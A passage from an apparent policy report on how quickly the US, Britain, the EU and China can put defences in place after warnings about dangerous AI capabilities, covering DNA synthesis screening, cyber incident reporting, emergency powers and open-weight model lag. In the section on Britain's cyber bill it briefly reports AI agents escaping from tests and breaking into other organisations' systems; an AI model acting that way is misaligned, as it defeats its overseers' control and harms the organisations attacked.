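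The requirements phase in over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Science. During that time NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the screening software. Its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening, but doubted that the money would arrive for so much work in so little time. The stopgap law's bar on new programmes makes this harder, though NIST may be able to treat some of the testing as an extension of existing work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected a heavy workload for each institution's biosafety officers.

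### Why a grant condition is quicker, and whom it misses

The exemption that lets agencies set rules for their own staff and contracts without notice and comment also covers grants. An agency can add a new term to its awards, and a university accepts the term when it takes the money. HHS, which funds much of American biology through the National Institutes of Health, waived this exemption in 1971 and reclaimed it in early 2025. A grant condition needs no new statute and no inspectors at each supplier, because much of the enforcement comes from the threat of losing research money.

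Policies that skip the comment process can still be slow. OSTP wrote the 2024 framework in 182 days, and funders were to apply it 362 days later. The 2026 policy took 549 days from the order and takes full effect 340 days after that. Both used grant conditions, so legal procedure cannot explain why the second took three times as long to write. Still, the 2024 framework's planned 18 months from order to effect is much shorter than the four and a half years CISA's reporting rule took just to reach final review.

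The condition does not cover anyone who does not take federal research money, including privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier that sells to both groups may find it simpler to screen everyone, and Esvelt hopes that most will. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy is therefore best at preventing carelessness or misuse in publicly funded laboratories, and gives weaker protection against a determined attacker, who is unlikely to have a federal grant.

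The rule also has limited reach abroad, and ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that access to the American market could still push foreign companies to screen, since they must meet the standard to sell to federally funded customers. That incentive would be stronger if the rule covered every American buyer. California's purchasing rule is narrower still and applies only to the California State University, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*.

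### How long after the warnings

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards to stop it helping people make biological and similar weapons, because the company could not rule out that the model was capable enough to need them. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, also as a precaution. Neither company claimed to have shown that a novice could make a weapon with its model, so these were weaker warnings than the British test of Mythos Preview.

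Laboratory evidence at the time was fairly reassuring. In a 2025 trial, AI chatbots did not help novices with laboratory work, and an analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Hands-on skill is hard to learn from a chatbot, but the result may not last because newer models may make fewer mistakes. AI also became more useful to experts. In August 2026 *Science* published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria and could contribute to new treatments, but the study showed that AI can help design a complete virus.

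The White House issued its policy 532 days after Anthropic's precaution. Trump had ordered the revision 17 days before the precaution, and his deadline fell 73 days after it. The policy binds people who buy DNA with federal money, but suppliers can choose whether to qualify. At the start of December 2026, more than 18 months after that first precaution, no federal law required American DNA suppliers in general to screen their orders. The laws on "select agents", the government's list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, restrict who may hold or transfer these agents and cover genetic material that can produce some of the listed viruses, but they do not require a company to check every order.

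### Attempts to bind every supplier

In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, according to FAI, the think tank that helped organise the letter (*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The AI companies were asking for a rule whose cost would fall mostly on other firms. The manufacturers' support is more persuasive because they would pay for the screening, though they would also benefit if cheaper competitors had to do the same. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that the rule would help them commercially because companies unwilling to screen would lose access to the world's largest market.

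The administration probably could not impose such a rule without Congress. Trump's May 2025 order asked for legislative proposals within 180 days to fill gaps in the government's authority, particularly over research without federal funding. In July 2025 ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) urged officials to approach Congress sooner. It suggested that Congress clarify the select-agent statutes, or a similar law, so that agencies could regulate DNA synthesis. The 180 days ended on 1 November 2025. The following June, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking OSTP, in a letter, what extra authority it needed, if any.

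NTI identifies two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, and wants their sponsors to combine them. ChinaTalk credits the Senate effort to Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and describes a House bill from August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan as narrower. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. NTI proposes that a combined law cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, and that Commerce issue binding rules within a year of enactment. If Congress passed such a law in March 2027 and Commerce met the deadline, the rules would arrive by March 2028, almost three years after Anthropic's precaution.

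When British ministers began considering legislation, the country had only voluntary guidance, published in 2024. The Straits Times reported in August 2026, in *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, that one option was to amend existing laws to make suppliers verify that customers were legitimate and report suspicious requests. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers to screen orders. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on the text before it becomes binding, and that usually takes well over a year.

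### What health emergency powers can do

Gronvall supports screening, but argued after the November policy that governments should put more resources into vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences that would work against both natural and deliberate pandemics. The United States has strong emergency powers for those defences, and can use some of those powers before anyone falls ill.

| Power | Does it need an existing emergency? | What it speeds up |
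|---|---|---|
| Emergency use authorisation | No, a significant potential for one can be enough | Use of unapproved vaccines, tests and treatments |
| Liability protection | No, a credible future risk is enough | Companies' willingness to supply them |
| Public health emergency declaration | Yes | Grants, contracts and waivers of some rules |

**Emergency use authorisation** lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allow a medical product before full approval if it finds that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. Pfizer applied for authorisation of its COVID-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020 and received it 21 days later, more than eight months before full approval in August 2021. Pfizer still had to develop the vaccine and run a large trial first.

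The PREP Act, which Congress passed in 2005, protects companies and health workers from most lawsuits over products used against a declared health threat. The health secretary can declare a threat while it is only a credible risk. In 2008 the health department did so for smallpox and anthrax, although neither was causing an outbreak. An AI evaluation could therefore help justify protecting the makers of a new vaccine or treatment well before an attack.

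A public health emergency declaration lasts 90 days and can be renewed. It lets the health secretary award grants and contracts, draw on a reserve fund if Congress has put money in it, and waive some paperwork. If the president also declares an emergency, the secretary can relax some Medicare and Medicaid rules for hospitals. The secretary declared one for COVID-19 on 31 January 2020, a month after the first reports from China. A test result alone would probably not justify a declaration, because the law requires an emergency to exist.

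The government could not use any of these three powers to make a DNA supplier screen its orders, before or during an outbreak. They allow medical products, protect those who supply them and release money, but they do not let the health department regulate companies that sell genetic material. The department's separate power to stop the spread of communicable disease would be a weak basis for a screening rule. The Supreme Court read that power narrowly in August 2021, when it ended the federal pandemic ban on evictions, and a screening rule would apply long before there was any disease to spread.

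The select-agent law is a more plausible basis for acting early. In November 2021 the health department used it to add a category of laboratory-made coronaviruses to its list, although no outbreak of those viruses had occurred. It did so through an interim final rule that took effect the day it was published. The department could probably list another dangerous agent just as quickly after an AI warning, but requiring every supplier to screen every order would need a much broader reading of the law, so ARI wanted Congress to clarify it first.

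## Britain, the European Union and China

At the end of 2026, Britain, the EU and the US were still working on proposals to make all DNA suppliers screen their orders. Rules on reporting cyberattacks allow a closer comparison, because all three and China have been writing them in recent years.

| Rule | Count starts | Duties apply | Time taken | First report due within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting rule (CIRCIA) | March 2022, law passed | Late February 2027 at the earliest | About 5 years | 72 hours |
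| British cyber bill | July 2024, announcement | After further regulations | More than 28 months so far | 24 hours |
| EU network security directive (NIS2) | December 2020, proposal | October 2024, though most member states were late | 46 months | 24 hours |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | September 2022, proposal | September 2026 | 4 years | 24 hours |
| Chinese incident reporting measures | December 2023, draft | November 2025 | 23 months | 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

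The counts start at different stages. The American one leaves out the time Congress spent on the law, and the Chinese one leaves out regulators' work before they published a draft. Even with that time left out, none of these governments wrote such a rule within the 3 to 12 months by which open-weight models trail the leading ones.

### Britain's cyber bill

Since 2018 Britain has required the main operators in health, energy, drinking water, transport and digital infrastructure to protect their networks and report serious incidents. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend these rules to more companies. The government announced the bill in the King's Speech, its annual statement of legislative plans, and published the details the following April, according to TRT World's *New law seeks to forge Britain's digital shield*.

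| Date | Days since the announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2024 | 0 | The King's Speech announces the bill |
| 1 April 2025 | 258 | The government publishes a policy paper |
| 12 November 2025 | 483 | The bill enters the House of Commons |
| 16 June 2026 | 699 | The Commons passes it |
| 19 October 2026 | 824 | The government tables an amendment on AI |
| 24 November 2026 | 860 | The Commons considers the Lords' amendments |
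| 7 December 2026 | 873 | The Lords are due to consider the Commons' response |

More than half of this time passed before the bill reached Parliament. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page, a Commons committee finished examining it on 24 February 2026, but MPs did not debate it again for 112 days, by which time a new session had begun. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview during those 112 days.

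Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026) explains that the bill would cover larger companies that run other organisations' IT systems, most sizeable data centres, and firms that remotely control large amounts of household electricity use. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers. Operators would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of Britain's signals intelligence agency that advises on cyber defence, would receive both. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) adds that operators would also have to report significant breaches that had not yet interrupted a service. These reports would be especially useful after an evaluation warning, because they could reveal intruders before any damage occurred.

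Some of these duties will apply only after the bill becomes law and ministers write secondary legislation, the detailed regulations made under the Act. According to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, these regulations and the accompanying guidance are expected to settle which incidents companies must report, what security they need and who counts as a critical supplier. If the bill became law before Christmas and the regulations then took a year, the delayed duties would apply about 20 months after the April warning.

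Once in force, the law should make later changes faster. Ministers could extend it to more companies without a new Act and issue binding directions for national security, according to Felix's *Building a resilient nation*. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a government amendment that describes these as directions for "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". The power to issue them would be the closest British equivalent of the one TSA used on pipelines in 2021. TRT World noted some unease about giving ministers so much discretion.

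The government changed its mind about AI while the bill was in Parliament. In February 2026 an opposition MP, Ben Spencer, proposed that incident reports should state whether an autonomous machine-learning system had failed in a way new to that industry (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). The minister declined, saying the bill should not single out one technology. Over the summer AI agents escaped from tests at several companies and broke into other organisations' systems, and on 19 October the government tabled its own amendment on AI incidents. It promised that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

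Commentators disagree about how far the new clause reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller, in *Cyber security*, described a much narrower power to gather information after an incident in which someone lost "oversight or control" of an AI agent. He thought this too weak because companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all, though his company monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in wider reporting. He also reported that when the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of an incident the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Operators will probably have to wait for the regulations to learn what the clause covers.

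### Emergency regulations

Britain's broadest emergency power is in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do. They could, for example, order water companies to disconnect equipment or let officials take over private property. They cannot ban strikes, conscript people or change the Human Rights Act. The regulations lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them. Even with approval they lapse after 30 days, although the government can make new ones.

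The government must meet three conditions first:

- An emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen.
- The regulations are needed to prevent, control or reduce its effects.
- The need is urgent, and existing law would be too slow or might not work well enough.

An emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to supplies of money, food, water or energy, and to communications, transport or health services. A large cyberattack on hospitals or the power grid would qualify.

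No government appears to have made emergency regulations under the 2004 Act. Under its predecessor, a 1920 law, governments declared twelve states of emergency, mostly because of strikes. The best opportunity to use the newer Act came in March 2020, when ministers instead closed businesses under a 1984 public health law and asked Parliament for a Coronavirus Act, which became law six days after they introduced it. Ministers argued that they had known about the virus early enough to legislate in the ordinary way. Some constitutional lawyers disagreed and thought the 2004 Act's seven-day and 30-day limits would have given Parliament more control.

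A test result alone would probably not meet the Act's definition, though no court has decided the question. The emergency must at least be about to happen, and a test does not show when anyone will attack. A minister could still argue that the existence of a model able to shut down water supplies is a "situation" that "threatens" serious damage, since the wording does not require any damage to have occurred. Emergency regulations would also be harder to justify if the warning came months ahead, because Parliament would have time to pass a law, as it did in 2020. As with the American emergency powers, evidence of real attacks would strengthen the case.

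The new cyber bill would let ministers issue directions to the operators it covers. Existing law would then often be enough, which could make the Act even harder to use.

British emergency planning has a similar difficulty with early warnings. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's ranking of threats, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and treats AI as a long-term influence on other risks rather than a possible sudden crisis. A separate assessment in 2026 covered all 23 of the government's crisis response capabilities and, for the first time, included a team that deliberately looked for weaknesses. This second assessment may be more useful after an AI warning, because officials don't need to estimate how likely an attack is before checking whether they could restore a hospital's computers.

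### What Britain did without a new law

Britain's fastest measures were advice and repairs to the government's own computers. On 1 October 2026, 177 days after the Mythos Preview announcement, the NCSC published guidance on highly disruptive attacks, summarised in HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). The guidance covers how to make such an attack less likely, prepare people and plans for one, and restore a minimum service before the longer work of rebuilding. It adds advice on recovery to the basic precautions that the AI Security Institute recommended in April. In the autumn the NCSC also urged organisations to strengthen their defences against AI-powered attacks, according to Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026).

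The NCSC cannot make companies follow its advice, and many had not prepared for cyber incidents. Mondaq cites a survey in which 30% of British manufacturers said a cyber incident had affected them or their supply chain in the past year. Only half of those manufacturers had a response plan.

The government reported more progress on its own systems. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that two pilots with frontier AI models had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential flaws by 12 October, and that ministers planned to extend the pilots. The figure counts repairs but does not show how serious the flaws were or how many remain. The US published no comparable number for Gold Eagle. On the same day the government promised to consider stronger laws. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quoted Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute,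 a research body, who objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The AI amendment a week later partly addressed her objection.

Britain also depends on American companies for warnings about AI. In September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until US laboratories had tested them, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later said Britain had worked with the White House to keep its pre-release access to models. If that access ended, British officials might not learn of a dangerous capability until the public did.

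Britain's clearest advantage over the US is in funding. The government normally controls a majority in the Commons, and MPs vote part of each year's spending before the year begins, so departments do not shut down while politicians argue about the budget. The Treasury can also advance money for urgent needs from a standing Contingencies Fund before Parliament has approved it. By 3 December 2026, 240 days after the April warning, the Budget had set aside £154 million for cyber defence, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*. That sum included £60 million for a "Cyber Shield" that will use AI agents. In the US, the first regular budget request that could take full account of the warning will not fund anything before day 542 after the warning.

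The British government still committed money faster after visible damage than after a warning. In September 2025 it guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan for the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, about four weeks after a cyberattack stopped its factories. The loan was about ten times the size of the new cyber package, but the guarantee costs the government nothing if the company repays.

The Cabinet Office also promised to ban hospitals, schools, councils and infrastructure operators from paying ransoms, and to make larger companies report ransomware attacks. Ministers had consulted on the ban in early 2025. Parliament must still pass it as part of a separate National Security Bill.

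### The EU's powers over one AI model

Unlike Britain and the US, the EU has a law, the AI Act, with explicit powers to restrict a particular AI model. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and member states adopted it in 2024. Its main parts apply in stages.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
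| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and the change became law the following July. That took eight months, compared with 39 for the Act itself, so the EU can legislate fairly quickly when it wants to. The postponement matters little after an evaluation warning, because these duties concern AI that companies choose to use. They would make a water company check an AI system that ran its pumps, but would not protect the pumps from an attacker using a different AI.

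The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are more useful. It can demand information from a developer and evaluate the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model.

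If testers found that a newly released model could take over hospital networks, the scientists could alert the Commission. The Commission would then ask the developer for its test results and run further tests. Before restricting the model, it would normally have to give the company at least 10 working days to respond, but it could skip that step in an urgent case. The process would probably take weeks. The US Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 in three days, but it relied on a disputed reading of export law and gave no detailed reasons. The Commission would have a clearer legal basis, would have to explain its decision and could face a challenge in the EU's courts. Neither body could recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

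The Commission gained these powers 117 days after the Mythos Preview announcement and a month after Anthropic had restored Fable 5. It does not appear to have published a decision restricting any model by early December 2026, but four months is a short time, and a dispute settled in private might never become public. Its best-known action on an AI product that autumn came under the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms and search engines. In September it designated ChatGPT under that law, as Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026) reported. OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's wider risks, starting four months after the designation.

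The EU may also get some warnings from developers before a model is dangerous. Under its voluntary Code of Practice, a developer sets risk tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. It then estimates when its models will reach that tier, so that officials can prepare, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Developers must also report an incident within two days if it causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and within five if it is a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer that doesn't sign the Code must show compliance with the AI Act another way.

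### Late national laws

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every EU country, whereas a directive requires each of the 27 member states to pass its own law. NIS2, the directive on network security, covers operators in 18 sectors, including energy, water, health and transport. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write it into national law, and 23 missed the deadline. In May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 that had still not fully done so. Germany's law took effect on 6 December 2025, 415 days late.

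The Commission can take a country to court for missing the deadline to write NIS2 into national law, but this often takes years. A hospital in one country may therefore have had to report attacks within 24 hours while a hospital across the border did not. An official who wanted to use NIS2 after the April 2026 warning would have had to check what each country's law required.

The Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation on the security of software and connected devices, avoided this problem. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to report a flaw that attackers are using, 72 hours to provide more detail, and 14 days after a fix becomes available to submit a final report, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. The duty began 157 days after the Mythos Preview announcement, in time for the surge in flaws that AI tools were finding, because the Commission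 had proposed the law four years earlier. Manufacturers do not have to meet the Act's security requirements until 11 December 2027, and Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* noted that the technical standards many will need to check their own products were not yet available.

### China's emergency plans

China has a single framework for all emergencies, built in the early 2000s. The framework, which officials call "One Plan, Three Systems", consists of written plans for each type of disaster, supported by assigned institutions, working procedures and laws. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. In February 2025 a new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases under the heading "mass monitoring and prevention".

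Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is limited because a place on a list does not show who would act or what they would do. Their paper is also partly a proposal, and the documents it discusses differ greatly in status.

| Document or idea | Status | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding | Security assessment and registration before public release |
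| National Emergency Response Plan, 2025 | Official policy | AI on the list of risks to monitor |
| Emergency response guide for generative AI, 2025 | Official guidance | Four levels of severity, and steps for companies in each phase |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, 2025 | Voluntary, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Warning lines and red lines for dangerous capabilities |
| Compulsory frontier safety policies | The researchers' proposal | Developers commit in advance to safeguards at each capability threshold |

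The binding rules mostly concern content, discrimination and ordinary security, not catastrophes. The researchers want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers plan their response before a model crosses a threshold. Their paper gives no sign that the government has adopted either proposal.

Chinese regulators do not always write rules quickly, even when they do not need a vote in parliament. They published the draft of the Interim Measures in April 2023, and the final version took effect 126 days later, including a month for public comments. The official guide on AI emergencies took about nine months from draft to final version, and the cyber incident reporting measures took almost two years.

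China's main advantage over the US is its power over operators. The state owns the national power grid, the large telephone companies and the biggest banks, and the Communist Party appoints their leaders. An order to disconnect a device could therefore reach most large operators without a new law. Since 2021, China has also required software makers to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, while reporting to Gold Eagle is voluntary. Western security researchers worry that Chinese intelligence agencies can use these flaws in their own attacks before anyone fixes them. No public audit shows how quickly small Chinese hospitals or water companies install patches, so it is unclear whether orders from Beijing can overcome the kind of technician shortage that slows American operators.

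The COVID-19 outbreak is the clearest test of China's emergency system, though it did not test the country's cyber defences. The government closed off Wuhan 23 days after the city's authorities first reported the cases, and workers then built a hospital with 1,000 beds in about ten days. In the weeks before the closure, however, local officials played down the outbreak, and police reprimanded a doctor who had warned his colleagues. The government moved quickly once its leaders decided to act, but bad news reached the public, and probably the leaders, too slowly.

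A dangerous test result could meet the same obstacle. Chinese organisations do test models for dangerous capabilities. In November 2025 a government-affiliated institute reported on 15 Chinese models that write code and rated two of them high risk, based partly on how often people without expertise could use a model to produce a complete attack program. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results. If DeepSeek's tests had found a dangerous capability, Chinese officials might have heard about it, but foreign governments would have had to discover it themselves after the model's release.

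## Which defences could be in place within three, six and twelve months

Dangerous capabilities usually appear in closed models first, which gives defenders some months to prepare before an open-weight model catches up. If a capability first appears in a model anyone can download, governments have no time to prepare. Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A defence that takes three months would therefore probably be ready before most attackers had the capability, one that takes six would arrive at about the same time, and one that takes twelve would leave systems exposed for several months.

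AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models from February, and about as well on simulated corporate networks as a closed model from November 2025. Through most of 2025, the gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3, measured in October 2026. Epoch AI used different tests, so its higher figure does not show that the gap has widened again.

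These figures are averages over ordinary progress. AISI cautioned that its result does not predict when an open-weight model will match the jump that Mythos Preview made, and the US government's CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Defenders may therefore have more than seven months after an unusually large jump. But AISI thought its setup slightly underestimated open models, and a criminal who can get round a closed model's safeguards doesn't have to wait for an open one.

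### The defences compared

The times in the table run from the warning to the day a defence works, assuming that officials start at once, the main statutes exist, and nobody has yet drafted the particular order, rule or grant. Horizons marked "case" are based on the dates of a real programme, and those marked "judgement" are estimated from the steps involved.

| Defence | Authority needed | Source of money | Slowest step | Working within | Basis |
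|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch order to federal agencies, for named flaws | Existing CISA power | Agencies' budgets | Finding and testing affected machines | 3 months | Judgement |
| Patch order to federal agencies, full new timetable | Existing CISA power | Agencies' budgets | Agencies' preparation | 12 months | Case |
| Guidance to operators | None | Existing staff | Operators acting on it | 3 months, where operators have staff | Judgement |
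| Early model access for large firms | Developer's consent | Developers and partners | Repairing the flaws found | 3 months | Case |
| Early model access for hospitals and utilities | Developer's consent | No dedicated money | Criteria for access, then technicians | 12 months at best | Judgement |
| Hands-on help for small utilities | None | States, donors, existing funds | Number of helpers | 6 months, for a small share | Judgement |
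| Pipeline security orders: reports and assessments | Existing TSA power | Operators | Operators' assessments | 3 months | Case |
| Pipeline security orders: protective measures | Existing TSA power | Operators | Approving plans and installing | 12 months | Judgement |
| Incident reporting in all sectors | New rule under the 2022 Act | CISA and companies | Writing the rule | More than 12 months | Case |
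| Grants to small utilities | A programme open to them | Appropriation | Award, then installation | More than 12 months | Judgement |
| DNA screening for federally funded buyers | Grant condition | Suppliers, buyers and NIST | Writing the policy, testing software | More than 12 months | Case |
| Counter-drone equipment | Existing purchasing powers | Appropriation | Choosing a system and making it | More than 12 months | Case |
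| Replacement of old control systems | None for a willing owner, a rule to compel others | Owners or grants | Delivery and planned shutdowns | More than 12 months | Judgement |

**Patch orders.** CISA's June directive took 64 days to appear and another 180 to apply in full, which is too slow for a six-month target, even though CISA needed no new power. An order to fix a few named flaws would be much quicker, because agencies would not have to rewrite their policies first. Attackers are also getting faster. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received the updates. An agency that installs every update within three days would still be open to attack during that gap.

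Advice can reach operators almost at once. In July 2026 hackers attacked water systems in at least 12 states, and the US government tentatively blamed Iran (New Hampshire Bulletin, *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH’s water suppliers*, 2026). CISA urged utilities to disconnect vulnerable systems from the internet immediately (Farmington Voice, *Lawmakers Push New Funding After Cyberattacks on Water Utilities*). A utility can do that in a day if it has enough people to run the equipment by hand.

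**Early access to models.** Anthropic's partners could look for flaws from the day of the April announcement, so there is good evidence that large firms can get access quickly. The June export-control letter did interrupt access to the successor model for about two weeks. There is no comparable evidence for hospitals and utilities, and eight months after the warning the government still had not published how they could qualify.

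Hands-on help is the most likely way to reach some small utilities within six months. On 31 August Texas and the White House launched Project Watershed 250, which offers participating water utilities free assessments, defensive tools and help with repairs, according to MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026). Water Online's *Hunting Viruses In Your Water System* reported that the Water Watch Center opened soon after the July attacks. The center comes from the National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, a project linked to the DEF CON hacking conference, and serves utilities with fewer than 10,000 customers. Both schemes started within weeks, but their launch dates do not show how many utilities have received help.

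**Grants.** In August 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited applications for about $9 million from an existing grant programme for the resilience of drinking-water systems. According to EPA, only systems serving at least 10,000 people could apply. Applications closed on 6 October 2025 (WaterISAC, 2025). Around the end of August 2026, EPA announced $11.75 million for ten projects under the same programme. The dates suggest, but do not prove, that these awards answered the 2025 call. If they did, nearly 13 months passed between the invitation and the announcement. The winners still had to buy and install their equipment. The programme also pays for protection against extreme weather, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) criticised it for having no cyber requirements.

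A grant for smaller systems would probably take longer because it would also need new eligibility rules. This estimate is a judgement, since no federal cyber defence grant made in response to a warning has put working equipment in small water utilities.

**DNA screening.** Suppliers could start screening voluntarily within weeks because the software exists. The "more than 12 months" entry refers to the federal condition. The 2024 version was due to take effect about 18 months after the order, and the 2026 version will take 29 months. A rule covering every supplier would also require Congress to act.

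The first purchase of counter-drone equipment came about 16 months after the defence secretary's decision. A repeat order for a system that already works should be faster, as it was with the armoured vehicles, but only if the factory has spare capacity and Congress has provided the money.

The closest evidence on replacing old control systems comes from ordinary network equipment. In February 2026 CISA ordered civilian agencies to replace edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, that their makers no longer support. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* reports that agencies have three months to list the devices, a year to replace those already out of support, and 18 months for the rest. A pump controller is harder to replace than a router, because the new one must work with the pumps, sensors and alarms around it, and the operator may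 have to stop the water to test it.

Earlier preparation can shorten these timelines considerably. If another warning came in December 2026, an incident-reporting rule would already be under review at the White House, and companies might start reporting within six to twelve months. A DNA policy would also be due to apply in full by October 2027.

### What each emergency power removes

Officials can shorten some of these times, but most emergency powers remove only one kind of delay.

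| Power | Delay it removes | Delays it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Binding operational directive | Notice and comment | Agencies' preparation; all private systems |
| TSA security directive | Notice and comment | Approval of plans, installation, yearly renewal |
| Good cause exception | Comments before a rule takes effect | Drafting, lawsuits, installation |
| Is-informed letter | Writing a rule, approval by other departments | Existing flaws in computers; rival models |
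| Supplemental appropriation | Waiting for the next annual budget | Deciding to ask, hiring, buying, installation |
| Cyber Response and Recovery Fund | Waiting for a vote in Congress | Finding a specific incident, installation |
| Other transaction agreement | Much procurement paperwork | Obtaining money, unready technology, production |
| Urgent sole-source contract | Full competition | Obtaining money, production, security approval |
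| Defense Production Act priority order | Other customers' place in the queue | Factory capacity, installation |
| Emergency use authorisation | Waiting for full approval of a medical product | Development, trials, manufacture |
| British emergency regulations | Passing an Act of Parliament | Showing an emergency, installation, renewal every 30 days |
| Urgent EU restriction on a model | The usual 10 working days for the developer to respond | Investigation; copies people have already downloaded |

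Installation still causes delays in half of the rows because none of these powers increases the supply of technicians. A supplemental appropriation can pay for more technicians, and the recovery fund can pay for some work at an operator's site, but agencies and contractors still have to find the technicians.

A test result alone would also justify using some powers more easily than others. CISA and TSA can issue directives, and agencies can sign other transaction agreements, before any attack has happened. The recovery fund and the British regulations can be used only if an incident has happened or is imminent, and Congress has usually voted emergency money after visible harm. After an AI warning with no attack, officials would therefore find it easier to issue orders than to pay for the work the orders require. This would be a bigger problem for a town's water department than for a pipeline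 company, which can raise the money itself.

A defence that needs both a rule and equipment would require several powers at once. To put monitoring devices in hospitals quickly, for example, the health department might combine an interim final rule, money from Congress and an urgent contract. It could start work on all three on the same day, but a court could halt the rule, Congress could refuse the money, or a rival supplier could protest against the contract.

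### A small water utility, week by week

A hypothetical water utility serves 6,000 people and has two technicians who control ten pumping sites from their office over the public internet. Officials warn that a new AI model can take over the kind of controllers the utility uses. The utility decides to put a secure gateway, a device that lets only approved users through, in front of each controller. It does not have to wait for a rule because it is acting voluntarily.

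| Step | Length in weeks | Weeks, one step at a time | Weeks, with steps in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
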